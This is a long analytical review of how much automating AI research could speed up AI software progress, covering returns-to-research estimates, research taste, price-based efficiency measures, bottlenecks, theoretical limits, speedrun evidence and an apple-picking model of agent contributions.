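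That result depends on task length being a good guide to difficulty. Choosing what a laboratory should work on next may take an hour and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Within each task, the model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, so an AI system that does a task brilliantly is equivalent to a cheaper one that does it adequately. Tadepalli acknowledges this assumption but finds it easier to accept for single tasks than for research as a whole.

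### The value of a better model

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simpler way to combine quality and quantity:

effective AI labour = C^γ · K

K is the inference compute used for research, and C is the model's capability, defined as e^ECI, where ECI is its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index therefore multiplies C by about 2.7. The exponent γ sets how much a better model is worth compared with more compute for running the old one.

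They put γ between about 0.15 and 0.3, so one extra point on the index would be worth 16% to 35% more inference compute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would be worth 11 to 120 times as much inference compute. The uncertainty in γ therefore matters most when the models' scores are far apart.

The evidence for this range is weak. It comes from a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on how far developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the report is out of date, and that their own calculation divides results from one study by results from another that used different tasks and a different generation of models.

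Under the formula, enough inference compute can always make up for a weaker model, which is the same problem as with the first-year students. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, GPT-4o's time horizon levelled off at roughly ten minutes as computing power increased, while GPT-5's passed two hours. No realistic amount of extra computing power would have let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. A constant γ may therefore be reasonable for comparing similar models, but it understates the value of a large improvement.

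The effect of more capable AI on research depends on AI labour's share of research spending as well as on γ. In this model, one extra point of capability raises total research input by γ times that share. If the share were 10%, a point would add only 1.5% to 3%.

### Research taste

Much of the difference between a good researcher and a great one is research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill in language models, separates it from engineering skill, which many benchmarks already measure.

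The AI Futures Project expects taste to matter most once AI can do all of a laboratory's programming. In the first stage of its model, AI learns to do that programming, which lets the laboratory set up experiments faster. In the second, AI's taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. After that, AI does all the research, and further improvements in its programming help less and less because there isn't enough computing power to run more experiments. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more useful.

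In simplified form, the model multiplies taste by the number of experiments:

research effort = taste × experiments

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month, and 20 of them lead to useful improvements. More AI programmers can't raise the number of experiments much, but researchers who chose experiments twice as well would find 40 improvements with the same computers.

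Suppose taste doubles m times whenever software efficiency doubles. Progress can then accelerate through better taste alone if m is greater than β. This is the usual condition, with better taste in place of a larger workforce. It doesn't include λ, because better taste doesn't cause more duplication, and it doesn't require more experiments. With the settings preferred by Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, 38% of simulations meet this condition.

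Nobody has a good way to measure m. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. It extends this pattern to AI systems better than any human, up to a limit. A system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as well as the median researcher. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the pattern among human researchers, but it can't show whether judgement that much better is possible. The AI Futures Project says that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses.

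Taste may also depend on computing power more than the model implies. Researchers develop it by seeing which experiments work, and what they learn goes out of date as methods change. AI systems that ran few large experiments might have trouble developing good judgement about them.

### A slower company

Greenblatt and Lifland consider the value of more and better researchers by imagining fewer and worse ones. They compare three companies that have the same total computing power, spread over different lengths of time.

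| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like today's median | A typical mixture | All among the world's best |
| AI chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a year at a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. For them, the year lasts 50 years and the chips run at one-fiftieth of their normal speed.

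Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match what the slow company achieved in its week. If losing that much labour slows progress at least tenfold, they argue, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by at least as much. Their best guess is a 20-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives about 23-fold for 50 times as many researchers working 50 times as fast, with no allowance for better staff. Both figures depend on judgement, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

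Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why gaining labour might help less than losing it hurts. To allow for duplicated work, they make the slow company's staff only five times smaller but the automated company's 50 times larger. They also accept that a few excellent researchers may matter more than the quality of the rest. The automated company mainly replaces average researchers with excellent ones, which may help it less than losing its best people hurts the slow company.

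Another reason is that companies may already have roughly the right balance of researchers and computers. A farmer with a hundredth of the water the land needs would grow much less wheat, but one with 100 times more than it needs would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance matters much, because the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless.

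One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* challenged that reply, arguing that the scarce input is the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, which didn't grow over that period. Another replied that an automated laboratory could aim for smaller models, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, so that it could run many more relevant experiments. That reduction in compute is equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. But some discoveries need large models. Researchers probably couldn't have developed reasoning models by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2.

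Another objection in the same discussion is that the slow company would be badly organised. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher but only a week to use them, and normal training runs take longer. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have developed shorter training runs and automated more of its experiments. Some of the slow company's poor performance therefore comes from using the wrong methods, and that part isn't evidence of how much extra labour would help. This effect seems real to me, but nobody can say how large it is.

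### How good is AI's research judgement?

Early direct evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared decisions made by human researchers and Claude models in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the human choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The improvement is large for such a short period, but a win rate measures only how often the model chose better, not how much its choices mattered. A model could choose better in most minor decisions and still choose worse in the few that determine whether a project succeeds.

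Other work that Cunningham and colleagues review gives mixed evidence on how well AI systems do research. Chenglei Si and colleagues found in 2025 that reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts at autonomous research in which AI systems showed weaknesses in both taste and execution.

AI does worse on a 2026 benchmark in which it has to pick the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the expert answer in 60% of 92 comparisons, while experienced safety researchers would agree in an estimated 77%. Fable 5 scored 48% when it had less computing power for thinking, so extra thinking may partly make up for weaker judgement. The weakest of the leading models tested agreed with the experts about 41% of the time, which is no better than chance.

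With only 92 comparisons, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Experts also find these judgements difficult. Other researchers agreed with the labels just 53% of the time before the benchmark's developers had researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the confident answers.

### Why capability could raise r

Estimates of r based on efficiency alone are too low for automated research if a more capable model helps more than extra copies of the old one. The range for γ gives a rough idea of the difference. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the formula from Cunningham and colleagues, that gain is equivalent to multiplying inference compute by 2.0 to 3.9, or doubling the AI workforce between one and two times. Davidson and Houlden's figure of two doublings, which comes from different evidence, is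 at the top of that range. Their starting estimate of 1.4 for image recognition would therefore become 1.4 to 2.7, before any reduction for a fixed supply of computing power.

Developers can use the gain from a better training method to build a stronger model or a cheaper model of the old quality, but they can't use the same gain for both. The correction for capability therefore replaces the correction for running costs instead of adding to it.

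The size of the correction depends on whether more capable models also have better research judgement. If they do, the added capability could be worth more than two doublings, because better choices avoid both duplication and the shortage of experiments. If they mainly get better at programming, a laboratory that already has plenty of AI programmers would gain much less from each new model than γ implies.

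## Do returns differ between pretraining, post-training and running a model?

AI software research includes different kinds of work, such as filtering training text, designing practice problems for reinforcement learning and writing faster code for finished models. A single value of r covers them all, but their returns may differ, and AI may take over some of them sooner than others.

The overall r depends on whether the gains from different activities multiply. If one team halves the computing power a model needs and another team halves what remains, efficiency rises fourfold. In that case, if research in both teams grows at the same rate, the overall r is the sum of their separate values. Two activities with an r of 0.6 each would then pass the threshold together, though neither would alone. But if each team can reduce only the computing power used in its own activity, the overall r is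 an average of the two values, weighted by each activity's share of the total computing power. The same two activities would then have an overall r of 0.6.

### Better data or better models?

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much pretraining progress came from better training text and how much came from better recipes for building and training models. They took a published recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because comparing pretraining losses would have been misleading for models trained on different texts.

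At the largest scale, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 12.0, and six years of better models the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. Together the gains come to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Data contributed 3.6 doublings and models 1.9, so about two-thirds of the progress came from data.

The gains from data and from models hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects accounts for 88% of the variation in scores, so returns seem to add up here. If research on data and research on models had each doubled every year, r would be 0.6 for data, 0.3 for models and 0.9 for the two together.

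Nobody has published how research effort divides between data and models. If, to use made-up figures, research on data grew 2.5-fold a year and research on models 1.6-fold, both would have an r of about 0.45. The larger gain from data therefore doesn't show that data work has higher returns.

The result also depends on the starting year. The 2019 recipe is GPT-2's, which already used a Transformer. According to the curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a gain of about 220-fold at this scale. If Patel and Han had started a few years earlier, models would probably have contributed more than data.

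Patel and Han's experiments were also tiny compared with the training of leading models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, but even 10^25 is a million times the 10^19 used in Patel and Han's largest runs. With the usual balance between model size and data, a run of 10^19 operations uses about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). The 2019 collection already contained about nine billion, so the gain from data probably came from better text rather than more text.

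Patel and Han suspect that text quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. A strict filter can also leave so little text that a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Changes to the model may matter more at large scale, because many were valuable mainly for making larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or within memory limits. The easy benchmarks are another limitation, because text that helps a small model answer multiple-choice questions may not help a large one do research.

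Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's argument that much of the past progress in data is the kind automated researchers could make by trial and error, training models on different texts and keeping whatever worked best. If so, AI might speed up data work early. But the trials would use experimental compute, and small trials could favour a data filter that harms performance at the scale of a leading model.

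Data work might not keep producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge (2025) among those who think a shortage of high-quality data could limit AI's capabilities. They also cite the opposing view of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that most software progress lets developers get more out of the same data, so data would not become a bottleneck. Patel and Han add that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much, which would leave progress dependent on artificial data. Their experiments didn't test artificial data. If it is a poor substitute, the r for data work should fall sooner than the r for model design.

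### Gains that pretraining loss misses

Pretraining loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.903 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904 on OpenAI's test text. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in a comparison by Kaplan that Faisal reports. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to about a 30-fold increase in effective compute, at 4.5 points per doubling. That conversion rate comes from the public index, so it may not fit Anthropic's version exactly. The scores of three successive Claude Sonnet models also rose, from 130 to 140, with almost no change in loss.

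GPT-4.5 gained less from a better pretraining loss. Its loss of 0.876 was the lowest of OpenAI's four models, but the model scored only 137. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the same loss data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

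An r based only on pretraining would therefore leave out most of what OpenAI's researchers achieved in that period. But it would be wrong to count the whole 30-fold gain as better software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, their models began to write out their reasoning, and the models used more computing power to answer each question.

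If half of the gain, in log units, came from extra computing power, the other 1.7 came from better methods. If research on post-training doubled over the same period, r would be about 2.5. If it grew tenfold, which is possible for a field that had only just become a priority, r would be about 0.7. The comparison shows that post-training gains were large, but we can't determine the returns from it because OpenAI hasn't published the growth of this research or the computing power behind it.

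The gains may also be narrower than the scores suggest. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on this set-up. If post-training mainly improves skills used in the training tasks, its value for automated research depends on how much of the research resembles those tasks.

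It's also unclear how far post-training can go without better pretraining. Pachocki sees most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Raschka says a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and learns to use it in post-training. If they are right, post-training would eventually run out of unused ability. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows room for about five doublings of effective compute at one level of pretraining loss, though some came from extra computing power.

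### Separating efficiency from price

The efficiency of finished models matters most directly for automated research. Outsiders usually estimate it from prices, which also depend on hardware costs and companies' profit margins.

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a fall that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts at roughly 725-fold. That is about 80-fold a year, much faster than the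 average.

Prices can fall this quickly without software improving as fast. Suppose a task cost $13 last year and costs $1 now. If the price of computing power fell 1.4-fold and competition forced companies to halve their prices relative to their costs, together these would explain a 2.8-fold fall. Better software would account for the remaining 4.6-fold fall.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects. They multiplied per-token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This avoids the common mistake of judging reasoning models by their price per token, which can be low even when they use many tokens. The researchers estimated that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value at the time.

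Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, to remove the effect of competition. A company that charges much more for such a model than its computing costs will lose customers to cheaper rivals, so prices should stay close to those costs. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Tadepalli's figure for running efficiency is almost the same, at 3.2-fold.

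The table shows why the separation matters. It divides each rate of decline by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, 0.86 log units a year, as if better software caused the whole decline.

| Measure | Fall per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.0 |
| Best-value models, all companies | 5- to 10-fold | 1.9–2.7 |
| Open models, after removing hardware gains | about 3-fold | 1.3 |
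| Best-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond | 31-fold | 4.0 |
| Worst-scoring group of models on GPQA Diamond | 1.7-fold | 0.6 |

Only the third row comes close to measuring software alone, but it has weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain after accounting for hardware. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so if it took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year. When they included all models, not just those offering the best value, prices fell almost half as fast. They also had very little data on software engineering, the benchmark closest to AI research. Their estimate there is uncertain enough to be consistent with no progress, and they had too few open models to separate efficiency from competition.

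Some of the threefold gain may also depend on growing training compute. Developers can train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends. Reaching a given level of ability this way takes more compute in training, but the model then needs less compute to run. Patel and Han write that leading models go up to 100 times beyond the recommended amount for this reason. With a fixed stock of computers, developers would have to take the extra training compute from experiments or from running the AI researchers. That would make the r for automated research lower than the price data suggest.

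These differences are large enough to determine whether automated research speeds itself up. In Tadepalli's simulations, it never did when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the range, but it did 85% of the time when progress was in the fastest fifth.

### When AI improves only one part

If AI is much better at some kinds of research than others, progress may speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe this with a model in which a system needs two processes and their computing costs add up:

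1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Since 1/A is the computing power needed for a fixed amount of work, the equation just adds the computing power each process needs to get the total.

Suppose an hour of work by an AI researcher takes 100 units of computing power, 99 for writing code and 1 for reviewing it. AI can make the writing more efficient but not the reviewing. Suppose also that research into more efficient writing has a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, so its r is 2, and that AI does all of this research on a fixed stock of computers. The table shows what happens as writing code becomes more efficient.

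| Efficiency of writing | Units for writing | Units for reviewing | Overall efficiency | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 1 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 1 | 39 | 3.0 |
| 256 | 0.4 | 1 | 72 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 1 | 91 | 0.3 |

The pace of progress triples at first. But reviewing soon takes up most of the computing power, so making writing even more efficient saves very little. Overall efficiency can never rise more than 100-fold, even if writing comes to need no computing power. Someone who measured r early on would find a value close to 2 and wrongly expect the acceleration to sustain itself.

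The size of the spurt depends on the share of computing power used by the part that AI improves. If writing took 90 units and reviewing 10, the pace would rise by about 20% before it fell. With 50 units each, it would fall from the start, even though r is 2. As long as λ is no higher than 1, overall progress in this model can accelerate only while the part that AI improves takes more than half the computing power. In practice, people would keep improving the other part, so progress would slow towards the pace of their improvements instead of stopping.

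Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its results easily, such as making finished models run faster or getting better results from them. Changes to a model's architecture are harder to check. They also warn that some of the easier work has limited room for improvement. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of the maximum efficiency, researchers can at most double its efficiency.

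This model doesn't fit every pair of activities. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data helped about as much with an old model recipe as with a new one, so neither limited the gains from the other. The model fits better where a laboratory has to pay for each step separately, as it does for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running AI researchers. A short burst of progress in one step could turn into lasting acceleration if AI learned to improve the other steps before they made up most of the cost.

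## How much further can AI software improve before returns fall?

Every fixed task requires some minimum amount of computation, though for most tasks nobody knows how much. A program that adds up a million numbers, for example, has to read every one of them, so once programmers have removed all the wasted steps, more research can't reduce the computation it needs. Some limits on AI software are easier to calculate, since code can't run faster than the chips allow. Because of these limits, r can't stay above 1 forever.

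Some past progress probably came from gains of this limited kind. The 700-fold speedup in training a model as good as GPT-2 on the same chips came partly from getting more calculations per second out of them. According to METR (2026), the number of calculations needed fell only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or about 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Faster calculation would then account for the remaining 17- to 26-fold, a gain developers can't repeat many times. The split is uncertain because Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which measures cost instead of speed, puts the whole gain at about 75-fold.

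### The brain as a yardstick

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden consider how much more capability developers could get from a fixed amount of training compute. This limit matters more than the minimum compute needed for any one task, because developers use better software to build more capable models as well as ones that need less compute.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate from how efficiently people learn. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. If the trained AI does as much work per unit of computing power as a human expert, people learn 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

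They then guess how much better than human learning the best possible learning could be.

| Source of further gains | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data than a person sees | 10–100,000 |
| Learning only what is relevant to AI research | 3–10 |
| Better learning material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 |
| Extending the differences that make some people more able | 3–10 |
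| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 |
| Faster communication between copies | 3–10 |

Multiplying these factors gives about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, partly because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The first factor in the table is the largest and one of the least certain. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2 × 10^15 pieces of data under the Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden count one piece of data per second, which comes to only about 10^9 in 30 years. But a second of sight and sound could count as far more than one piece, and they acknowledge that a rule for language models may not apply to brains.

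Another objection is that counting only a lifetime of learning leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's learning algorithm. The brain shows that very efficient learning is possible, but not how much research is needed to match it. However, evolution probably didn't supply much detailed knowledge, because the human genome holds only about 10^9 bits.

The efficiency gap between AI training and human learning also depends on how much computing power it takes to train the first automated researchers. If 10^26 operations were enough, their training would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

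The middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for further gains is 11 orders of magnitude, which has no precedent. Even the 700-fold improvement since GPT-2 is less than three orders of magnitude.

### Falling returns on the way to the limit

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. If r starts at their median of 1.2, that happens one-sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, training efficiency has improved only about 70-fold by then. The gain is 10-fold if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and about 460-fold if it is 16.

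The next table shows an example using their central values, which are an eightfold speed-up at automation and a λ of 0.3. The limit is 36 doublings of training efficiency away, or just under 11 orders of magnitude. Each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of AI labour, because a more capable model is worth more than an extra copy of the old one.

| Doublings of AI labour | Gain in training efficiency | r | Length of next doubling | Time since automation |
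|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.2 | 11 days | – |
| 12 | 64-fold | 1.0 | 9 days | 4 months |
| 24 | 4,100-fold | 0.8 | 12 days | 8 months |
| 36 | 260,000-fold | 0.6 | 33 days | 15 months |
| 48 | 17 million-fold | 0.4 | 13 months | 5 years |

The pace never rises more than 27% above where it started. AI labour still doubles about 32 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before automation. However, 20 of those doublings come after r has fallen below 1. In this example, the initial jump contributes far more than the later acceleration.

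The result depends heavily on how r declines. If r stayed at 1.2, software would reach the limit in about ten months, whereas in the table, where r falls, it is only two-thirds of the way there after five years. Davidson and Houlden accept that their assumption about the decline could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall early because further gains require huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

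### What a mature contest has left

Nobody can observe AI software near its limits, but some smaller problems have received years of attention. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR sorted the records by how original they were and where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Substantially adapted techniques contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Fairly simple changes together made training about 21 times faster, while deeper ideas contributed only a further factor of about 1.5.

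There seem to be fewer easy ideas left to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR's later study of the contest estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as a borrowed one.

The contest isn't necessarily close to its limit, because the work needed for each 1% gain has stayed roughly level among the later records. Ideas invented for the contest can also be more useful outside it. The contest's one early invention, an optimiser called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models thousands of times larger.

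AI systems share credit with people for four of the 77 records. METR rated none of the four as deep, though one of the systems found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. This is weak evidence that AI finds only shallow improvements, because four recent human records chosen at random might look much the same.

### When people become better value

The contest also let METR compare agents with people at different levels of spending. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

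METR estimates that each 1% gain costs $2,500 of human work. On that estimate, and counting the cost of the agents' experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 had an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and GPT-5.5 had one of $2,300. Two older models made no real progress, so their horizons were zero.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
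|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents usually made quick progress at first and then slowed. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less. Lower costs would let agents reach the same improvement sooner, but METR doubts the maximum improvement would rise much.

Some of the gains were also less useful than they looked. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected changes that worked only because they fitted the contest's exact target. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the code, most of which made small changes to the same few settings.

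METR may have understated the agents' ability by starting them from record 78, which already included improvements found by AI. Newer agents might also do better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly gaining the skills used in AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure.

An expenditure horizon also doesn't measure what people and agents can do together. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. So a better model can still speed up research even when an agent working alone would soon stop finding improvements.

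### Picking the low apples

Even if an agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, running it a hundred times may not give a laboratory a hundred times the benefit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree, and an agent to a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches. The robot picks quickly until those branches are nearly bare, and a second robot of the same height would have little left to pick.

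Let h be the share of apples within the agent's reach, and let x_H and x_A be spending on humans and agents. Then

apples left = h · e^(−a·x_H − b·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−a·x_H)

Here a and b measure how quickly people and agents find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples. For every $1,000 spent, people find about 1% of all the remaining apples, while agents find about 10% of those they can reach.

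| Budget | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $100,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is about $34,000, but a laboratory should switch from agents to people after spending about $13,500, because a person would then find more apples with the next dollar than an agent would.

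The model therefore predicts that each new generation of AI will produce a burst of progress, after which progress returns to the human pace. In practice the bursts might blend together, because companies release new models often and human discoveries give agents new things to improve.

Some evidence supports the first part of this pattern. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had already worked on the program extensively and had missed all of them. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what agents could add to a well-studied problem in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

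In August, METR (2026) looked for faster growth in public discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. It found no dramatic acceleration in the discovery of more efficient algorithms, though discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and those in mathematics somewhat. AI companies may have found more efficient algorithms without publishing them.

The apple-picking model also shows why a single value of r may not describe automated research. In a version based on Jones's law, returns to human work stay constant, while returns to an agent's work fall as it uses up the improvements within its reach. Measured r would be high soon after a new model's release and near zero after heavy use of that model.

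Agents could still sustain progress if the improvements they find help developers build more capable agents. Cunningham and Shetty add this to their model by assuming that the more improvements people and agents have already found, the harder the improvements the next generation of agents can find. Without further human work, progress continues only if there are enough improvements that are just slightly too hard for current agents to find.

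For example, suppose that picking 1% of the apples raises the next generation's reach by 1.5% of the tree's height. If each 1% of height holds 0.8% of the apples, each rise is 1.2 times as large as the last (1.5 × 0.8), and progress accelerates. If each 1% of height holds only 0.5% of the apples, each rise is 0.75 times as large as the last. The agents' reach then levels off after rising four times as far in total as it did in the first step, unless people pick some of the higher apples or find new methods that add more apples.

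Nobody has measured how many improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect relatively few easy ones in pretraining and more in prompts and the tools around a finished model, where agents can test changes with few resources. They describe the self-improving version of their model as only a proof of concept.

METR's scaling curves may eventually show when agents can perform as well as people. The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people are better value than agents, and it exists only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If that stopped being true across AI research, there would no longer be such a budget.

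## Do returns stay the same when research methods change?

Forecasts of automated research usually take an r estimated from past data and assume it will stay the same or fall gradually as software improves. But AI researchers changed their methods more than once during the period those data cover. Developers of language models switched from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, to Transformers after 2017, and in late 2024 they began to release reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

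One view is that r is a stable property of the field. On this view, new methods are just large discoveries, and the same value of r applies before and after each one. Another view is that returns fall within each method as researchers run out of easy improvements, and recover only when a new method makes more easy improvements available.

### How a chain of curves can look like one trend

Suppose each method allows three doublings of efficiency before researchers move on. With the first method, the first doubling takes 1 unit of research, including the work of discovering the method. The second takes 4 units and the third takes 16. Each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so r is 0.5 within the method. With the second method, the three doublings take 8, 32 and 128 units. The first doubling with the third method takes 64.

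From one method to the next, efficiency rises eightfold and so does the research needed, so the overall r is 1. If cumulative research doubles every year, efficiency also doubles about once a year, and after the first method it stays within about 30% of a steady trend. Measuring r over a decade would therefore give about 1. Measuring only the first doubling of research after a change of method would give 2.4, and measuring only the third would give 0.6.

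Real measurements are far too rough to reveal a pattern this small, so a long, smooth record of progress is compatible with both views.

The two views can lead to very different forecasts for automated research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. With a stable r of 1, every later doubling also takes a month. With a chain of methods, the first three doublings take one, two and four months, and the pace after that depends on how much research the next method needs. The table shows results for different amounts.

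| Research needed for a new method's first doubling, relative to the previous method's | Overall r | Time spent on the second method | Time spent on the third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | no limit | 27 days | 3 days |
| 4 times as much | 1.5 | 3.5 months | 7–8 weeks |
| 8 times | 1.0 | 7 months | 7 months |
| 16 times | 0.75 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 64 times (no reset) | 0.5 | 4.7 years | 37 years |

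So a field can have an overall r above 1 even if r is well below 1 within every method. That requires AI systems that can find new methods, not just improve the current one.

The table also assumes that research alone is enough to find a new method. If a new method becomes useful only with larger training runs, automated researchers with a fixed stock of computers might run out of improvements to the current method and stop making progress. Reinforcement learning is a possible example, because it needs a pretrained model that is good enough to succeed sometimes.

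The history of language models somewhat supports the second view. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. But r can be stable even if discoveries differ in size, so a few large ones aren't enough to reject a stable r.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of pace

If new methods reset returns, progress should speed up when developers adopt one. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures of capability:

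- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test

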